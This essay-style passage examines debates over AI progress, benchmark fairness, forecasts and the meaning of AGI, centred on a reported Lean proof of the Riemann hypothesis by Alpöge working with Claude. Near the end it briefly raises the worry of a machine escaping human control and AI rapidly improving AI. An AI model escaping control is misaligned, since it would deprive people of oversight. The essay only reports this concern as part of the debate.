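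### When is it fair to change the test?

Alexander ended his victory post with a mock memorial for the goalposts he accused skeptics of moving. Marcus accuses optimists of the same thing. In April 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by around the end of 2025. In August 2026 he predicted that it would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. The two predictions are worded differently, but Marcus is right that Musk pushed the date back without drawing attention to the first miss. People can also move the goalposts by making a test easier to pass, as Alexander did when he accepted a robot in a hat as a farmer.

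Some tests do need changing, however. Image models' scores on GenEval rose from 61 percent in 2023 to about 90 percent, and its automatic grader became unreliable. *EPIC* (2026) describes an audit of 227 pictures that the grader had marked wrong, in which GPT-5.5 judged 190 to be right. The audit covered only rejected pictures, so it can't show how many bad ones the grader accepted, and GPT-5.5 makes mistakes too. Still, a grader that rejects so many good pictures needs replacing, and in this case fixing the test would raise the models' scores.

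Some of the pronoun questions used to test GPT-2 in 2019 contained clues that gave away the answer. Removing those clues lowered GPT-2's score but made the questions a better test of whether it understood the sentences.

In both cases the flaw was there regardless of the results. Someone who accepts a test and objects to it only after losing is probably evading the result. By this standard, Marcus's reply to Alexander was fair. He had stayed out of the 2022 bet because he thought it was a bad one, and had written that June that the general phenomenon mattered, not the specific prompts. But he put no number on "easy to find", and without one, almost any imperfect system would prove him right.

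It also helps to concede the old result before proposing a new test. The mathematician Daniel Litt bet in 2025 against AI writing a paper good enough for a prestigious journal. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*, he had conceded by August 2026. It is also fair to clarify a test's terms, if this is done openly and while both sides can still object. Litt had questioned the proof-checking task in Brundage's bet, which led to a more precise version in which 20 papers from different areas of mathematics must all be converted correctly.

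Forecasters can also set targets that expose errors in both directions. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) picks two tasks in each of five fields, one that it gives AI about an 80 percent chance of doing by the end of the year and one that it gives about a 20 percent chance. The expected result is five successes out of ten, so nine would suggest the forecast was too cautious and one would suggest it was too optimistic. The author delegated much of the scoring to AI models, which is a weakness because they are hardly independent judges of AI progress.

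### A test for GPT-2

Suppose someone had claimed in February 2019 that GPT-2 could keep track of simple situations described in words, though less reliably than people, and that a model a hundred times larger, trained the same way, would do it better.

A typical question might be: "Anna put the key in the box and the coin in the drawer, then swapped them. Where is the key?" Another version would replace "swapped" with "counted", which changes the answer from the drawer to the box. A coin toss decides which version goes into the test. A program that always picks "box" because the word is close to "key" will be right about half the time.

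| What a fair test needs | How to do it here |
|---|---|
| A claim stated in advance | Publish the claim, the type of question and the passing scores before running either model |
| Unseen items | Write 800 new questions, use 400 for GPT-2 and lock the other 400 away for the larger model |
| A comparison with people | Give the same questions to adults and to five-year-olds |
| An independent judge | Have someone with no stake in the result keep the questions and the answer key |
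| A result that would count against the claim | GPT-2 scores below 55 percent, or the larger model beats it by less than 7 points |

The passing scores are set high enough that luck alone would rarely reach them. On 400 questions with two choices each, guessing averages 50 percent, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 points. A guesser would reach 55 percent only about one time in 40. The difference between two models varies more, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so a gain of 7 points is a reasonable minimum. The judge should count whichever answer the model assigns the higher probability as its choice, because sampling answers at random would add more luck.

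GPT-2 would probably have failed the first part, since it did no better than guessing on the pronoun questions without giveaways. Failing would have immediately cast serious doubt on the claim that GPT-2 could already do this, only less well than people.

The second part would have had to wait for GPT-3 in 2020. Alexander's 2022 retest of Marcus's prompts can't replace it, because he graded the answers himself and used a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further. A proper test would have given the original GPT-3 the 400 locked-away questions. A score of 52 percent would have supported Marcus's advice to consider other approaches. A score of 75 percent would have meant the method was improving at something GPT-2 could not do. If five-year-olds also scored 75 percent, GPT-3's remaining mistakes would have been weak evidence that it lacked an ability children have.

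## Why is it still disputed whether the progress counts?

People interpreted Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis differently. Within two days of its release in November 2026, Elon Musk had announced superintelligence, Marcus had denied that AGI had arrived, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun had complained that AI still can't learn to drive as teenagers do. None of these reactions relied on a flaw in the proof. They disagreed partly about facts not yet established, partly about what words like "AGI" mean, and partly about which achievements matter.

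### Who found the proof?

Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis is about prime numbers, which are numbers such as 7 and 13 that are divisible only by 1 and themselves. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any number x. For one million, it gives about 78,628, which is 130 more than the true count of 78,498. The hypothesis amounts to the claim that this error never grows much faster than √x, which is 1,000 when x is one million.

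Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. Dozens of people ran Alpöge's code without errors, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written programs checked the proof. Luke Sernau and collaborators have since produced a version of about 76,000 lines, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

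It is harder to say how much of the proof came from Claude. In his announcement, which thezvi quotes, Alpöge writes that he had Claude work with him to combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting. He then guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem, and after that the model began to leave him "in awe". The proof chains many copies of an operation called a theta lift, and his favorite example is Claude's suggestion for how long the chain should be. He says there were tens of such moments.

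Nobody outside Anthropic can check this account. Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or how much computing power he used, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out. He also admits that he doesn't yet understand all the mathematics in the proof.

An earlier failure suggests that Alpöge's guidance mattered. Live Science's *"This is what happened with Claude and me"* reports that in late July, Jarred Sumner of Anthropic gave the same problem to an unreleased version of Claude. It tried more than 600 approaches without success, though it made progress on a related question. But more than the person giving the prompts changed between July and November. Alpöge's timeline of the proof starts with a result that OpenAI announced on October 6, and he may have had a stronger model. To measure his contribution, Anthropic would have to give the same model the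 same problem without his hints.

Claude's contribution was clearly large too, since mathematicians had worked on the problem for 167 years without solving it. The mathematician Steven Strogatz, quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, called the pair "A very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse."

### Does success in mathematics carry over?

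Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but gave two reasons for not treating it as a sign of AGI. One is that an AGI would not have needed a mathematician to guide the whole process. This is a good answer to people on social media who thought AI had done it alone, but it is a strange standard for AGI. Hardly any human could have proved the Riemann hypothesis even with guidance, so needing help with it doesn't put a system below human level.

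His other reason is much better. Claude and Alpöge relied on Lean and on Mathlib, which holds more than two million lines of mathematics that people wrote over many years. Biology, business and robotics have nothing comparable, and people in those fields can rarely check an answer as definitely as Lean checks a proof. Marcus was reminded of Deep Blue, whose victory at chess led to little else.

The comparison is unfair in one respect, because Claude models also write software and answer questions on almost any subject. But a general model's best results can still depend on conditions that exist in only a few fields.

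Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI, drew a far more alarming conclusion from a similar premise. He expects the methods behind the proof to make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test. He and Marcus roughly agree about where such methods work best, but Marcus thinks most useful work falls outside that area. Yudkowsky thinks that improving AI falls inside it, and that better AI could then be used to do everything else.

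Whether AI research is that testable is an empirical question. A researcher can quickly measure whether a new training method lowers a model's loss, but it can take years to find out whether a research question was worth asking. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, argues that mathematical ability has much in common with the skills of AI research and expects the best models to be good enough at both within months. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers that possible, but also describes a world in which AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics yet struggles to plan a wedding. In Epoch AI's test on its employees' own work, the models performed more like the AI that struggles to plan a wedding.

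### What a teenager learns in 20 hours

LeCun was replying to Musk, who had written that superintelligence was here and welcomed everyone to the "Singularity". As NDTV (2026) reports, LeCun objected that no car has level-5 autonomy, the ability to drive anywhere in any conditions, even though companies have billions of hours of recorded driving and most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to doing what an eight-year-old can do without training.

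One reader replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. Those years do count, but at 16 waking hours a day they add up to about 99,000 hours, and a single billion hours is 10,000 times as much. The comparison is rough because it leaves out the head start that evolution gave the teenager, but it still suggests that people learn from far less experience. Another reader said that self-driving cars already carry paying customers and drive better than people. If so, LeCun's standard makes the machines look worse than they are, because a car can be safer than a human driver on the roads where it operates and still not be level 5.

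The best argument for Musk's word is that nobody had ever proved the Riemann hypothesis. But doing one thing better than anyone else is a narrow superhuman skill, which Deep Blue also had. If "superintelligence" means being better than people at nearly everything, LeCun's examples show that it has not arrived. They don't show that AI will soon stop improving at mathematics or programming, where a model can practice on millions of problems without wearing out a robot.

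### Are language models the wrong approach?

The proof reminded Häggström of Alexander's second post on GPT-2. In 2019, Alexander guessed that GPT-2 could not add four thousand and eight to two thousand and six, but that a similar program with a thousand times more data and computing power could. He then imagined giving such a program nearly infinite resources and the prompt "P != NP", which states another famous unsolved problem. The program would write a proof, because it would have learned to predict the next step of any proof.

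The guess about addition has come true. No one can check the scenario with nearly infinite resources as a forecast, and the Riemann proof came about differently. Anthropic had far less computing power than Alexander imagined, but it had reinforcement learning, Lean and Alpöge. Häggström calls the passage prescient, and it did anticipate what programs descended from GPT-2 might do, though it was less accurate about how they would come to do it.

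LeCun doubts that this line of work leads to general intelligence. He wants to train machines to predict what happens in the physical world, largely from video, instead of predicting words. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a related argument in a September 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen if it acts. Because the model has no goal in the world, he argued, it has nothing that could show it was wrong.

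That is a fair description of GPT-2. It fits newer models less well, because when their code fails its tests or Lean rejects their proof, they get the kind of feedback Sutton had in mind. But this feedback comes mostly during training, on problems a computer can mark. Sutton wants a system that keeps learning from whatever happens to it, as animals do, which the leading models still don't do.

François Chollet said in 2024 that the industry's focus on language models had set AGI back by five to ten years. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that the comment was circulating again this fall. Language models have since done very well on Chollet's own ARC-AGI puzzles, which makes his claim harder to believe but doesn't refute it, because nobody knows what the same money and talent would have achieved with another method.

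Others think that language models are a large part of what AGI needs, but that something is missing. The Russian article *Что будет после AGI* (2026) discusses an essay by Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind on what might follow AGI. Genewein says today's models have trouble learning continually, modeling the world around them, making decisions, and coming up with fundamentally new concepts. He says researchers disagree on whether improving current designs would fix this or whether it will take a new approach.

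The Riemann proof may be evidence about new concepts, but so far people disagree about what it shows. Marcus had heard of no new techniques or concepts in it, while Alpöge describes new ideas that amazed him. In March, the mathematician Terence Tao told Patel that solving such a problem would almost certainly take a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Tao was right, the proof contains one of these, though it might have come from Alpöge or the October result rather than Claude. Mathematicians should be able to find out by reading the proof.

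Most AI researchers in the March 2025 survey thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to achieve AGI. Someone who shares Genewein's doubts could have given that answer while also expecting AGI to be a language model with a few additions, so the survey doesn't establish that experts side with LeCun, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that they do.

### How good have the forecasts been?

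Almost nobody expected the proof in 2026. Days before it, the central estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus was 2035, and in October Tao had suggested 2050. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, gave a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium Prize Problems by the end of the year. The Riemann hypothesis is one of those problems. thezvi describes an exchange in which Claude put the chance of a proof within 40 days at 0.05 percent.

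One can always conclude that the problem was easier than people thought. Nate Soares, another writer on the dangers of AI, granted this but replied that much more efficient ways to build AI might then also be easier to find than expected. The mathematician Daniel Litt had noticed the same habit in himself. He told Epoch AI that after reading a model's proof it is tempting to say that the problem "wasn't that hard", and that this leads people to move the goalposts. Before the proof appeared, few people had given any reason to think the Riemann hypothesis was easy.

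The surprise was part of a pattern of underestimating AI progress. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with a year and a half of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most, and AI experts had also underestimated it. The heads of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to eighteen. Todd had underestimated progress too, in an article that readers criticized for accepting the companies' hype.

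This is a reason to take short forecasts more seriously than people did in early 2025, although a good record over 18 months is weak evidence about obstacles that nobody has reached yet. The forecasts have also become very short. The AI Futures Project predicted in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on November 10 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. Its members give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one company. Google DeepMind, however, said in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, so the evidence on this factual question is mixed too.

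Shane Legg, a cofounder of DeepMind, also moved his forecast forward on November 25. The news site Digg reports that he gives a provisional 65 percent chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, meaning a machine that can do the kinds of mental tasks people can typically do. The top of the AI Futures Project's range is the same 65 percent, but for a much more capable system, one that outperforms top experts at virtually every task. Any such system would qualify as Minimal AGI, so the most confident members of the AI Futures Project must think Minimal AGI at least as likely as Legg does.

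### Is AGI already here?

In a 2026 essay in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues argued that existing language models already have general intelligence. They reasoned that no person is good at everything, and that people make silly mistakes without being thought unintelligent, so it would be unfair to require a machine to be perfect or good at everything.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that such claims confuse high scores on tests, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. They say this flexibility has historically been central to the idea of AGI.

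The complaint about gaming doesn't apply to the Riemann hypothesis, because no company could have trained its model on an answer that nobody had. The result also shows how far the models have come since 2025, when Marcus's *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper* approvingly quoted an engineer who said they were decent at solving problems that people had already solved. The point about flexibility is harder to answer, because today's models don't learn a job by doing it. Chen and colleagues can say that a person who is brilliant at mathematics and hopeless at office work is still intelligent, but such a person can usually learn office work in a few months.

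Much of this argument is about what "AGI" means. Demis Hassabis, who cofounded and runs Google DeepMind, wants AGI to have the full range of human mental abilities. His proposed test is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. In October, The Free Press Journal reported that he expected AGI within two to three years. Most people would fail his test, so a machine could count as Minimal AGI for Legg, and as general intelligence for Chen, years before it satisfied Hassabis, even if all three agreed about everything it could do.

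### Answers or understanding?

Mathematicians have their own disagreement, which further results from Claude are unlikely to end. When Alpöge asked Claude to put the proof into words, it produced 250,000 pages that he called an "unreadable travesty of 'slop.'" Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said that mathematics is about the question "why?" and that the proof doesn't answer it. Andrew Granville of the Université de Montréal thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account before announcing anything.

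Tao said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the work and compared it to strip-mining, which takes everything valuable and leaves the landscape barren. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* connects his criticism to a 1994 essay by William Thurston, who wrote that mathematicians should measure their success by whether they help people think more clearly, not by how many theorems they produce.

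By Thurston's standard, the proof had achieved little by the end of November. That could change quickly, because the shorter version is less than half a percent of the original's length and readable explanations have begun to appear. James Maynard, a Fields medalist like Tao, said the proof could rank among the greatest results in mathematics once people properly understand it.

Even if it does, AI might still lack another ability that mathematicians value. After OpenAI released hundreds of results at once in October, its researcher Noam Brown said that AI still hadn't "solved math", because the company's model Astra wasn't building new branches of the subject (quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge). Live Science's *An Anthropic mathematician claims to have proven the Riemann hypothesis* argues that deciding which questions and answers matter will now be the scarce skill. Alpöge used this skill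 when he steered Claude. Someone who considers it central to mathematics can admire the proof and still think that Claude did the less important part.

### Does it matter whether we call it AGI?

Some people care more about how quickly anyone can put these abilities to use. Marcus quotes the journalist Jeremy Kahn, who observed that solving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't help a company negotiate a contract or work out its taxes. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan develop a broader version of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend on how fast people and organizations change. For instance, a hospital has to decide who is responsible for a machine's mistakes before it can rely on the machine, and a better model doesn't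 make that decision easier.

Like Marcus, Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones. They recommend reforming institutions and making society more resilient, and neither depends on whether a system qualifies as AGI.

Yudkowsky and Häggström would reply that this assumes people will keep control of the pace. A company can use AI to improve its own AI without waiting for hospitals or tax offices to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously but don't assume that it ends in superintelligence. The dispute about what matters is therefore also about facts, since the right priorities depend partly on how much AI can speed up AI research.

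### Power without likeness

In his 2022 reply to Marcus on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander allowed that he might be wrong about the brain. Even if language models don't think as people do, he argued, they might still be powerful and dangerous. In that case, he had no idea where they would end up. He wrote that they might replace people at every job or write novels, which sounded no crazier than predicting the shapes of proteins had a decade earlier.

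The Riemann proof is a better example of this than anything he had in 2022. In 2024 the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said that he would not want to meet an AI that could prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. Sutherland seems to have assumed that such an ability would come with many others. Claude's proof is correct, but Claude needed a great deal of human help to produce it and could not write a readable account of it. A person who could prove the theorem but not explain the proof would be very odd.

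Alexander's fallback argument gives up the claim that GPT-2 did a weaker version of what human thought does, but keeps the practical reason for caring about it. Anyone worried about losing a job, or about a machine escaping human control, needs to know what the machine can do, whether or not it thinks like a person. The argument also counters the common reassurance that a model can't do much because it lacks real understanding.

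But a system's likeness to people still matters, because it is one of the few ways to predict what the system will be able to do next. If language models did what people do, only less well, we would expect the remaining gaps to close as the models improve. If they work differently, they could be superhuman in one field and stay poor in another for a long time, and success at mathematics would be a weak guide to success at running a business. The fallback argument is therefore a good reason not to dismiss these systems, but a much weaker reason to expect that they will soon be able to do everything people can.
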